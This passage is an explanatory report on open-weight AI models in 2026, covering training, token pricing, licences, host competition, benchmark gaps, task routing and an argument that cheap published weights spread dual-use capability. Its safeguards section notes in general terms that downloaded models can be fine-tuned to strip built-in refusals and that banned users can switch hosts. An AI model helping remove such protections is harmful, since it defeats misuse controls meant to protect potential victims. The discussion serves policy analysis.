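# Cheap open-weight AI models in business and the spread of dangerous capabilities

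## What open-weight models are and why their low price raises a safety question

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download them, run the model and modify it. The best-known AI products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on closed models, whose developers keep those numbers and sell access on their own terms. During 2026 many companies moved part of their work from closed models to open-weight ones. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) lists relief from rising bills among the main attractions.

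Open-weight models raise a safety question because everyone downloads the same files and nobody supervises how they are used. A firm that wants cheap help with its software gets the same model as a criminal who wants help breaking into that firm.

### Weights, tokens, inference and fine-tuning

The models discussed here are large language models, which produce text or computer code by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A developer starts with an architecture, a fixed plan of calculations, and fills it with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It then trains the model by feeding in enormous quantities of text and adjusting the weights until the predictions become good. Training a leading model takes thousands of high-end processors running continuously for weeks or months, according to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). KIberblick's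 *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 of them.

All that spending produces a file. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected, so they would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. Running a model that large takes a bank of specialised processors, which few people own but anyone with money can rent. Smaller models need much less computing power. Models range from under one billion weights to nearly three trillion, according to Gillin, and the smallest run on a phone.

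Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Sellers charge for it by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. They usually quote prices per million tokens, with a higher price for the text the model produces than for the text the customer sends. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for its open-weight model Ergo, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). At those rates, condensing a 7,500-word report (10,000 tokens) into a 750-word summary (1,000 tokens) costs 1.3 cents. The cost rises when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps and rereading its earlier work as it goes. In a comparison of coding models that Mistral published, models averaged millions of tokens per task.

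Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A company might fine-tune a model on its own customer correspondence so that the model's replies match the company's products and tone. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation takes less because it leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added numbers. Anyone who has the weights can use either method with any data they choose.

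### Three ways to use a model

A company can pay to use a closed model through its developer's service. The company opens an account, and its programs send text over the network to the developer's computers (or those of a cloud partner, such as Microsoft for OpenAI), which send back the answer. The developer sets the price and the rules and can see the traffic.

A company can also rent an open-weight model from a host, a business that runs models, often ones made by others, and sells access to them. The customer still has an account and pays for tokens, but several hosts can offer the same model and compete on speed and price. Nagle and Yue name Groq, Cerebras and Together AI among them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that another host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Amazon's Bedrock service also hosts models from Mistral,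 Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Moonshot, according to eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*. Both arrangements are hosted access, because the customer uses a model on computers that someone else runs.

A company can instead download the weights, usually from the website Hugging Face, and run the model on machines it controls. It pays for hardware, electricity and staff, but no per-token fee. Its data stays in-house, and no outside party sees what it asks the model to do.

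One model can be available in more than one of these ways. Amazon sells access to Ergo on Bedrock and also lets customers copy the weights to their own hardware, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Kimi K3 was at first available only through Moonshot's own service, and within three days of the launch Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough computers to meet demand. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) cites this as one reason a company might give away such an expensive model. Once the weights are out, other firms can run the model for customers its maker could not serve.

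### Open weights, open source and licences

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires an open source AI system to come with all the necessary code, data and parameters, on legal terms that the organisation approves. For the weights to count as open source, the code that produced them and information about the training data must also be available. Few leading developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement. There are exceptions outside that group, such as a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

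The distinction matters to researchers who want to reproduce a model or find out what went into it. It matters much less here, because anyone with the weights, suitable computers and freely available software can run or fine-tune the model.

Licences can also restrict what a user may do. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, modify and sell the model free of charge, with two commercial conditions. A business that sells access to models, and whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. These terms are stricter than those for the previous generation, K2, which had only the condition about displaying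 the name (Willison, 2026). Amazon sets the same $20 million threshold for hosts of Ergo and adds an acceptable use policy. Mistral's licence for Large 4 is free until the user starts selling access to the model.

So the commercial restrictions mainly affect large hosts, and an ordinary company that runs a model for its own staff will rarely notice them. They also do little to stop a criminal, because a licence is a legal condition and nothing in the model file checks whether the user has complied.

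### Who publishes the leading models

Most of the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. Moonshot put the weights of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Z.ai publishes the GLM series, DeepSeek the V4 series, and the phone maker Xiaomi the MiMo series. Outside China, Mistral released Large 4 in late October and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The chipmaker Nvidia also publishes open-weight models, including the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, which AWS offers to its customers. Meta, Google and OpenAI publish some open-weight models but keep their best ones closed.

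*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

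The gap between open-weight and closed models also varies widely from test to test, so a single figure for the lag is incomplete. In Amazon (2026), a table of test results published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, ahead of every closed model listed. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Kimi scores 13.1 and Ergo 20.5, against 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon ran both tests itself and had an obvious interest in making Ergo look good beside other open-weight models. But the gap is also wide on FrontierSWE v2, another coding test, for which Amazon took the scores from an independently run leaderboard. Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 scores 30.2 on that test, against 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.2.

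### Dual-use capability and safeguards

A dual-use capability is one that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Finding flaws in software is the standard example. Mistral advertises Large 4 to security teams for its skill at finding a flaw in a program, reproducing it to confirm that it is real, and repairing it. An attacker also needs to find and reproduce the flaw, but leaves out the repair. Some knowledge of biology and chemistry is also dual-use, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask some of the same questions.

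Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards. Some are built into the weights, so they come with the model when someone downloads it. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, as Mistral did with Large 4. It can also use data filtering, which means removing material on a dangerous subject before training so that the model does not learn it. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

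Other safeguards work only if an operator controls access to the model. The operator can filter requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can also monitor for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests that look harmless individually, then ban the account or ask for proof of identity before restoring it. When someone finds a trick that defeats the model's refusals, the operator can block it for every customer at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine measures in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one layer may catch what another misses.

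A host of an open-weight model can apply all of these measures, because requests pass through its computers. But each host decides whether to do so, and a customer banned by one can try another. When the model runs on a private machine, there is no operator to apply them. Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and the user can alter the weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that others can fine-tune a released model to get around its built-in protections. Misuse also becomes harder to trace, as IISD, a sustainable development institute, notes in its summary of the 2026 edition of Bengio's review.

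Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from every user in a day, but deleting an open-weight model's page on Hugging Face does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies work without an account, a network connection or any contact with the developer, and releasing a corrected version does not replace them. If someone discovers a dangerous ability six months after release, the developer cannot remove it from those copies.

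### The argument in five premises

Put together, these facts suggest an argument that the savings and the danger have a common source. It runs as follows.

1. Publishing a model's weights drives the price of using it towards the cost of the computing.
2. For much business work, a cheaper model is good enough.
3. The same file contains abilities that are useful for serious harm.
4. Hosted access holds back some people whom a download does not.
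5. What those people gain from the download exceeds what they already had.

Therefore, the economics that help businesses also spread dangerous capability.

The premises about price and business work explain why companies want these models and why developers and hosts find it worthwhile to supply them. If either were false, published weights might still be dangerous, but commerce would do less to spread them. The claim about harm depends on all three of the other premises. If developers could leave out the dangerous abilities, businesses could have the savings without the risk. If everyone with bad intentions could already get what they wanted through an account, a download would give them nothing more. If attackers already had tools just as good, the release would not add to the harm they can do. The harm a release adds beyond what would happen anyway is its marginal risk.

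Someone could also accept all five premises and the conclusion, and still favour publishing weights because they think the savings and other benefits outweigh the added harm.

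## Why the price of an open-weight model falls towards the cost of running it

The argument's first premise is that publishing a model's weights drives the price of using it towards the cost of running it. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, and each additional token costs very little to produce.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $500 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run, and that the developer expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date. To recover the training cost, the developer must charge $5 per million tokens on top of the running cost. A closed developer can try to charge the full $6, because customers who want that model can't buy it from anyone else. If the developer publishes the weights under a permissive licence, a host can download them for free. The host makes a good profit at $5, until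 a second host takes its customers by charging $4. Hosts keep undercutting each other until the price covers only computing, staff and a normal profit, with nothing left over to repay the $500 million.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b comes close to this textbook case. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone sell access without paying OpenAI. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes each request to one of its listed hosts, and its *OpenAI* listing for the model showed 20 hosts in late November 2026. The cheapest charged $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens, and the most expensive charged $0.35 and $0.75. Part of the price difference reflects speed. Two hosts at the lowest price produced 11 and 22 tokens a second, while one at the highest price produced 822 and still handled about a tenth of the model's traffic there.

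### The cost of a million tokens

Anyone who runs a model can work out the computing cost with one division:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

The second number is the machine's actual output, so idle time raises the cost per token. A hypothetical server costs $24 an hour and can produce 18 million tokens an hour. If it is busy all the time, a million tokens cost $1.33. If it is busy one-fifth of the time, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, and a million cost $6.67.

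The chip research firm SemiAnalysis makes the same calculation from tests on real hardware. In its *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, one Nvidia B200 chip handled about 44,500 tokens a second, or 160 million an hour, while giving each user 50 tokens a second. This cost 1.1 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together.

Faster answers raise that figure, because a chip serves many users at once and must serve fewer of them to answer each one faster. In SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*, which uses a different mix of input and output, the B200's cost rises from 3 cents per million tokens at 117 tokens a second per user to 8 cents at 216. Nvidia's older H100 costs less per hour than the B200 ($1.17 against $1.73 for a very large cloud company that owns its chips), but it produces so many fewer tokens that each million costs at least four times as much.

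Competition has pushed prices down towards these costs. SemiAnalysis calculated its 1.1 cents per million tokens using eight input tokens for every output token. For that mix, the cheapest gpt-oss-120b hosts on OpenRouter charge about 4.3 cents, roughly four times the cost of the chip at full load. The difference has to cover idle time, staff and any profit, and most hosts pay more for chips than a cloud giant does. A host whose chips were busy a quarter of the time would earn roughly enough to pay for the chips, with nothing left for staff or profit.

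Most large open-weight models also keep costs down by using only part of their weights for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, much of the network is divided into blocks, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights at a time. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, according to DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026), and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, according to NVIDIA. Each token therefore takes an amount of calculation closer to that of a much smaller model. The machine must still hold all the weights in memory, since any block may be needed next, so serving one user of Kimi K3 takes nearly as much memory as serving many.

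### Renting or owning the machines

A host's main advantage is that its customers don't all need the server at the same time. An office that buys the hypothetical $24 server and keeps it fully busy for 40 hours a week leaves it idle for the other 128, so its tokens cost about $5.60 per million. A host with customers in several time zones might keep the same server busy most of the day and night, and could make a profit charging $2 per million.

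Hosts also lower prices to attract work to quiet hours. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists off-peak rates at half the peak rates, and the peak hours match the working day in Beijing. Moonshot charges 60% of the standard price for work that can wait, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*.

Owning a server is cheaper than paying a host when a company has enough steady work. If a host charges $2 per million tokens, the owner of the $24-an-hour server breaks even at 12 million tokens an hour, which is two-thirds of capacity around the clock. A firm that processes documents all night might manage that, but one whose staff ask occasional questions won't. The cost comparison also changes when the model is small enough to run on a machine the company would need anyway. Millward reports that the technology firm Presidio is giving about 50 of its heaviest-using engineers more powerful laptops to run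 small models locally.

### What buyers pay

List prices at the end of 2026 don't divide neatly into cheap open-weight models and expensive closed ones. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, mostly from the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who tracks them on his blog.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | $8 | $40 |
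| Gemini 4 Carbon (scheduled price from 1 December) | closed | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | $2 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek's peak price) | open | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| Amazon Ergo | open | $1 | $3 |
| GPT-6 Luna; Claude Haiku 5.5; Muse Ember (shorter prompts) | closed | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b (cheapest host) | open | $0.03 | $0.15 |

The best open-weight model costs a quarter as much per token as the most expensive closed models, but the same as GPT-6.2 Sol. Small closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cost less than a tenth as much per input token as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only gpt-oss-120b is cheaper, but it is more than a year old and far behind on current tests.

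Publishing a model's weights can lower its price, and so can competition between closed developers. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% (Willison, 2026, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). OpenAI said its own models had made the service cheaper to run, but it announced a saving of only 20%, so much of the cut probably came out of its margin. A closed developer can later raise the price or withdraw the model, whereas any host of gpt-oss-120b that raised its price would lose customers to other hosts.

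Prices per token can also mislead, because some models produce far more tokens than others to finish the same job. Willison reproduces figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for the cost of running its full set of tests on each model. Kimi K3 cost $3,658, GPT-6 Astra $5,324 and Claude Fable 5.1 $13,129. Astra cost about one and a half times as much as Kimi K3, although its list price per token was then more than three times as high. The open-weight GLM-5.3 cost $2,503, slightly more than the closed Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was selling at half its planned price.

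Discounts for repeated text make the comparison harder still. An agent that rereads its earlier work sends the same tokens repeatedly, so the host can store part of the calculation and charge much less for those tokens. According to OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* listing, customers of one host paid an average of 14 cents per million input tokens, although most hosts list $3.

### When hosts do not compete freely

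The price falls towards the running cost only if hosts are free to undercut one another. Kimi K3's licence limits that freedom by requiring hosts with revenue above $20 million to reach an agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that when the weights came out in July, most of the first seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. Artificial Analysis also found that Moonshot, Baseten and Databricks charged the same price. There has been some undercutting, and OpenRouter has listed one host at $1.85 and $9.50.

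The usual price looks well above the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the running cost of Moonshot's previous generation at 32 to 39 cents per million tokens. For the same mix of input and output, K3's list price works out at $4.33 before any discount for repeated text. K3 has nearly three times as many weights, so it costs more to run, but probably not ten times more. Payments to Moonshot and a shortage of machines, which let sellers charge more, may each account for part of the gap.

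According to a Reuters report summarised in Exploring ChatGPT (2026), Alibaba is preparing a similar licence for Qwen3.8 Max, under which large commercial users would share revenue. If other developers follow, the price of the newest open-weight models will settle at the running cost plus a fee. Businesses that sell access pay the fee, so a company that runs K3 for its own staff still pays only for computing.

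Even under a permissive licence, hosts don't always cut their prices to near the cost of running the model. Hosts pay nothing to license DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet several of the 17 in OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* listing charge exactly DeepSeek's peak price, while others charge half of it or less. DeepSeek's price seems to serve as a reference point, which a host can match when customers care more about speed or reliability than price. The claim that prices fall towards running costs holds best for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which has a permissive licence, modest hardware needs and many hosts.

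### Why developers give the file away

If competition removes the margin that would repay training, publishing the weights looks like a mistake. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects (not Interconnected), argues that very few businesses have a real financial reason to do it. It names Nvidia as the exception, because Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) adds that Nvidia also has a defensive motive. If many firms train and run models, none of them may grow strong enough to design its own chips and stop buying Nvidia's.

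Cloud companies have a similar motive. Amazon earns money when customers run Ergo on its Bedrock service, which uses Amazon's own chips. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud.

Developers without a large cloud business can still sell hosted versions of their models. Moonshot and Z.ai sell subscriptions for coding, and Interconnects reports high demand for them, even though the weights are public. Most people would rather pay for a cheap service that works than set up the model themselves.

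Publishing a model's weights can also weaken a rival. A company that earns its money elsewhere, such as from advertising, gains little by selling model access and may gain a lot if nobody else can charge much for it. Google followed this strategy with Android and Chrome, which it gave away to protect its search business. Meta gave similar reasons for publishing its Llama models, and said in 2024 that selling access to AI was not its business model. The strategy is hard to sustain when each new model costs billions of dollars. In 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, and it now sells Muse Ember by the token.

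A free model also attracts developers faster than a sales team could. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face by August 2026. The original developer can learn from that work and use it in its next model.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure how much that future benefit matters. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, using data from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for its weights, licence, training data, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running.

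Jamison and Yu treat the market as a two-stage game in which companies choose how open to make their models and application developers then choose which model to build on. Using monthly counts from Hugging Face, they estimated that more openness increased adoption, but that the effect shrank as a model's quality rose and turned negative for the strongest models in the sample. They also found that having 100 more developers build on a model was associated with a gain of 0.05 in the quality of the company's next model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

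The final step assumes that each company opened its models up to the point where a little more openness would cost as much as it brought in:

cost of a little more openness = φ × extra adoption now + ν × resulting gain in later models

Here φ is how much each extra adopter is worth to the company today, and ν is how much the company values better models in future. Jamison and Yu estimated that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the cost, so the companies' choices made sense only if they expected a return later. Only Qwen had a clearly positive short-term return. The estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

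The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Jamison and Yu had no data on what openness costs a company. They assumed that φ was 2.5, worked out which costs would make the observed choices sensible, and then used those costs to estimate φ again. The new estimate was 0.03. Using it in the calculation made the results unstable, so they left the two values inconsistent. The long-term benefit was still the larger part when they started from 1 or 5. Every model in the sample had published weights, so the result compares degrees of openness and is only indirect evidence about the decision to publish weights at all. The estimate of expected future benefit could also include the effect of motives missing from the equation, such as state support.

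Xu and colleagues study a theoretical market in which a developer chooses its licence fee and its openness together. The developer sells to a business that adapts the model for its own customers, and a rival later offers its own model. The business's experience with the first model makes it cheaper to stay with that model, but anything the developer discloses can also make the rival's model easier to adopt.

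If experience creates little loyalty, the developer does best to be fully open and charge a high fee before the customer leaves. If loyalty is somewhat stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but discloses less, to make switching harder. If loyalty is very strong, the developer cuts the fee so that the customer uses the model more and learns more about it. The developer can then be more open again. Full openness can therefore go with a high price, provided the developer still collects a fee. This fits Kimi K3 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose licence gives DeepSeek no fee from other hosts.

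### Copying, subsidy and whether low prices can last

Critics object that the low prices depend on somebody else's money. One version of this objection is about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers distil American closed models, Artzi writes, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If the closed developers hid more of their models' work or ran short of money, the cheap copies would stop improving.

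In the other version, the Chinese state supports open-weight developers as industrial policy. Artzi thinks this is likely, and in keeping with how China has built up other young industries. He adds that outsiders probably can't tell how much these companies depend on subsidies. The government could also change such a policy.

Both claims are hard to settle. Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent accusations of distillation because of the timing and because they question how well the technique works, while others have found evidence for the accusations. According to Interconnects, distillation improves quality a bit and is becoming harder, because training an agent now depends heavily on the practice environments and prompts that a laboratory builds, which are easier to hide than a model's answers. The accusation also doesn't fit every cheap open-weight model, since OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b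 itself.

A stronger reply is that distillation and state support reduce the cost of making a model, while a host's price has to cover the cost of running it. The American host DeepInfra did not pay to train DeepSeek V4 Pro and sells it for $1.30 and $2.60, less than DeepSeek's own peak price. Investors may be covering losses at some hosts, but SemiAnalysis's figures for gpt-oss-120b suggest that even the lowest prices can exceed the cost of the chips, at least for a host that keeps them busy. If distillation and state support ended, hosts could still sell the existing models at about the same price.

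New models are more exposed to a loss of support, because a developer that lost it would have to charge more, attach a fee to its licence as Moonshot has done, or stop publishing weights. Prices can rise even now. DeepSeek earlier charged $0.435 for input to V4 Pro and $0.87 for output, and its peak price is now three times as high for input and four and a half times as high for output.

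## Which business tasks a cheaper model can do, and how companies divide the work

Cheap tokens save a company money only if the cheaper model does the work well enough. The argument's second premise is that it does for much business work. A few properties of a task largely explain whether a cheaper model can do it well enough.

### What makes a task simple

For this purpose a simple task has four properties, and a company can check each of them before it switches models.

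- The company does the task in high volume. Testing and connecting a new model costs money once, while each task saves only a few cents. If the switch costs $50,000 and saves 8 cents a task, the company needs 625,000 tasks to get its money back.
- The inputs fall within a narrow range. If next month's requests will look like last month's, a test on old requests is a good guide to how the model will perform.
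- The output is cheap to verify. A program, or a person in a few seconds, can tell whether it is right.
- An error costs little, and someone can put it right afterwards.

Whether a task suits a cheaper model does not depend on how hard people find it. Most people would struggle to write down a fast phone call word for word, yet call transcription nearly meets the definition of a suitable task. Anyone can write a two-line reply to a regulator, but that task is less suitable because a wrong reply could be expensive.

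| Task | Volume | Inputs | Checking the output | Usual cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sorting | high | narrow | cheap | a short delay |
| Call transcription | high | narrow | slow, so done by sample | low |
| Document extraction | high | narrow for standard forms | cheap for some fields | low to high |
| Code review | medium | broad | cheap for warnings, hard for missed flaws | low to high |
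| Long autonomous coding | low | broad | expensive | high |

Cheaper models are best suited to sorting tickets, which are requests for help from customers or employees. The model only has to choose among a few dozen queues, and if it chooses badly, the team that receives the ticket notices and passes it on.

Call transcription is harder to verify, because someone has to listen to the recording. Errors matter little if managers use the transcripts to spot common complaints, but they matter more if a transcript is later used as evidence of what a customer agreed to.

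Document extraction means copying particular facts, such as the date and total of an invoice, into a database. A program can easily check the total by adding up the lines of the invoice, but it can't confirm a payment deadline that way. Amazon's Ergo reads only text, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, so another program would have to convert a scanned invoice to text first.

In code review, a model reads a proposed change to a program and looks for mistakes. A programmer can judge most warnings quickly, so false alarms take up little time. But when the model misses a flaw, nothing in its output shows it. A cheap model is therefore useful as an additional reviewer, but relying on it alone is risky.

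Long autonomous coding has none of the four properties. Each job is different, automated tests catch only some mistakes, and reading thousands of lines of new code takes a skilled person hours. Small differences in reliability also add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to 22%. Real agents can catch and fix some of their own mistakes, so their actual success rates are higher, but a slightly weaker model still falls further behind as the job gets longer.

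### How Ergo compares on different tasks

Amazon's published results for Ergo show how much the gap depends on the task. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. On 3 December, two days after Ergo's release, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers of the model. The cheapest charged $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, slightly less than Amazon's $1 and $3.

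The table gives a selection of Amazon's figures for Ergo and three closed models. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Kind of work | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | professional work | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA | professional work | 86.2 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| DeepSWE | coding, public test | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
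| AI SWE | coding, Amazon's own tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | science | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | very long tasks, Amazon's own | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 72.6 |

On AutomationBench-AA, Ergo is level with Opus 5.5 and about six points behind Fable 5.2. On GDPval-AA, it is less than five points behind Opus 5.5 and slightly ahead of Fable 5.2. On Ultra Long Horizon, Fable 5.2's score is more than three times as high as Ergo's.

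AutomationBench-AA supports the premise better than GDPval-AA does. Its scores come from an independently run leaderboard, and they range from 3.0 to 76.4 across the 13 models in Amazon's full table, so the test separates weak models from strong ones. GDPval-AA barely separates the models, and Amazon ran it itself. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78.7 on it, despite scoring 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA and zero on Ultra Long Horizon. Almost any recent model may be able to do the work in GDPval-AA, which would support the premise, or the scoring may miss differences that a customer would notice.

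The two coding tests also rank the models differently. Ergo beats Opus 5.5 by three points on DeepSWE and trails it by 20 on AI SWE. Amazon built AI SWE from work in its own businesses and says it kept those tasks out of Ergo's training. DeepSWE is public, so any developer can prepare a model for similar problems. A company choosing a model would learn more from a private test on its own work than from either of these.

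Amazon chose which tests to publish and could have left out any that made Ergo look bad, so the large gaps are more convincing than the near ties.

Mozilla divides tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In its September comparison, both open-weight and closed models can do tasks that take less than eight hours. Closed models lead on tasks of eight to 12 hours, and open-weight models catch up about four months later. Newer models have since moved both limits. The comparison uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. A company that needs a model to succeed more often would have to set a much shorter limit.

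Ergo is also cheap per task. On AI SWE it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Including the money spent on failed tasks, each solved task cost $2.16 with Ergo and $2.70 with Kimi. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo cost about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 on this test, which puts Opus at roughly $14 per task. Ergo still failed about a third of the tasks, so a company would need some way to find the failures and give them to a better model.

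### How routing works

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that the company expects to handle it well enough. A full system works as follows.

1. The company runs a sample of its past requests through several models and scores the answers, to learn which kinds of request each model handles well.
2. When a new request arrives, a program called a router estimates how difficult it is. The router may follow a fixed rule, such as sending every call summary to the same model, or use a small model to classify the request.
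3. The router sends the request to the cheapest model that did well on requests of that kind.
4. A program or another model checks the answer. It might confirm that the totals add up, or run the software's tests.
5. If the answer fails the check, the router sends the original request to a stronger model.
6. Staff inspect a sample of the accepted answers and adjust the rules.

The first step can take months. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes SmartBear, a software company that was at this stage in August. Its vice president of AI, Fitz Nowlan, was testing where Chinese open-weight models would make financial sense and planned to route some prompts to them if the results were good.

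Some companies skip the estimate of difficulty and always try the cheap model first. They pay for both models on hard requests, but can still save money overall. On AI SWE, trying Ergo first and giving Opus 5.5 only the failures would cost about $6.30 per task ($1.41, plus 34.6% of $14.10). This is less than half the cost of using Opus for everything, and it would solve at least as many tasks. The calculation assumes that failures can be identified for free and without error. A benchmark comes with a scoring system, but a company may not know that its code is wrong until customers complain.

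Changing models in the middle of a job can be expensive. The new model can't use the calculations that the host stored for the old one, so the company loses the discount for repeated text. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens for new input to Ergo and $0.03 for stored input. If a router moves a job with 200,000 tokens of history to Ergo, Ergo's first reading of that history costs 20 cents, compared with 0.6 cents if Ergo had been doing the job already. Routers therefore save the most money when they choose a model at the start of a task and stay with it.

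A router can also sort requests by confidentiality. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, switches between open-weight and closed models depending on how sensitive the task is, and keeps customer data away from outside frontier models. Machine Heart (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, describes this in its summary of a Financial Times report.

Organisations use seven models on average, and 52% chain or coordinate several, according to a report by the technology company F5 cited in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). Those figures include systems in which different models do different steps of a job, so they don't show how many companies route requests to save money.

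### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a company has a million tasks a month and its usual model costs $0.10 per task, so its monthly bill is $100,000. It then installs a router that sends 80% of the tasks to a model that costs $0.01 per task. An automatic check on each of those answers costs $0.001, and the 5% that fail go to the usual, stronger model.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
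|---|---|---|
| Tasks that go straight to the stronger model | 200,000 × $0.10 | $20,000 |
| Tasks that go to the cheap model | 800,000 × $0.01 | $8,000 |
| Checks | 800,000 × $0.001 | $800 |
| Tasks done again by the stronger model | 40,000 × $0.10 | $4,000 |
| Total | | $32,800 |

The company saves $67,200, or about two-thirds of its bill. It is easier to see what the saving depends on by looking at a single routed task:

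saving per routed task = strong model's price − cheap model's price − cost of the check − (share sent back × strong model's price)

With the numbers above, that is $0.10 − $0.01 − $0.001 − $0.005, or 8.4 cents.

Routing can save money even if the cheap model often fails, as long as the check catches the failures. At these prices, routing would break even with 89% of the answers going back to the stronger model, although customers would have to wait longer. The check also has to be cheap. A person paid $30 an hour would use up the whole saving by spending about ten seconds on each answer. That cost can be left out of the comparison only if someone would have read the stronger model's answers anyway.

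Mistakes that nobody catches are far more expensive. Suppose that a further 1% of the routed tasks contain errors that the check misses and that the stronger model would not have made. That is 8,000 extra errors a month. The saving disappears once each error costs an average of $8.40, because:

break-even cost of an error = saving per routed task ÷ rate of extra uncaught errors

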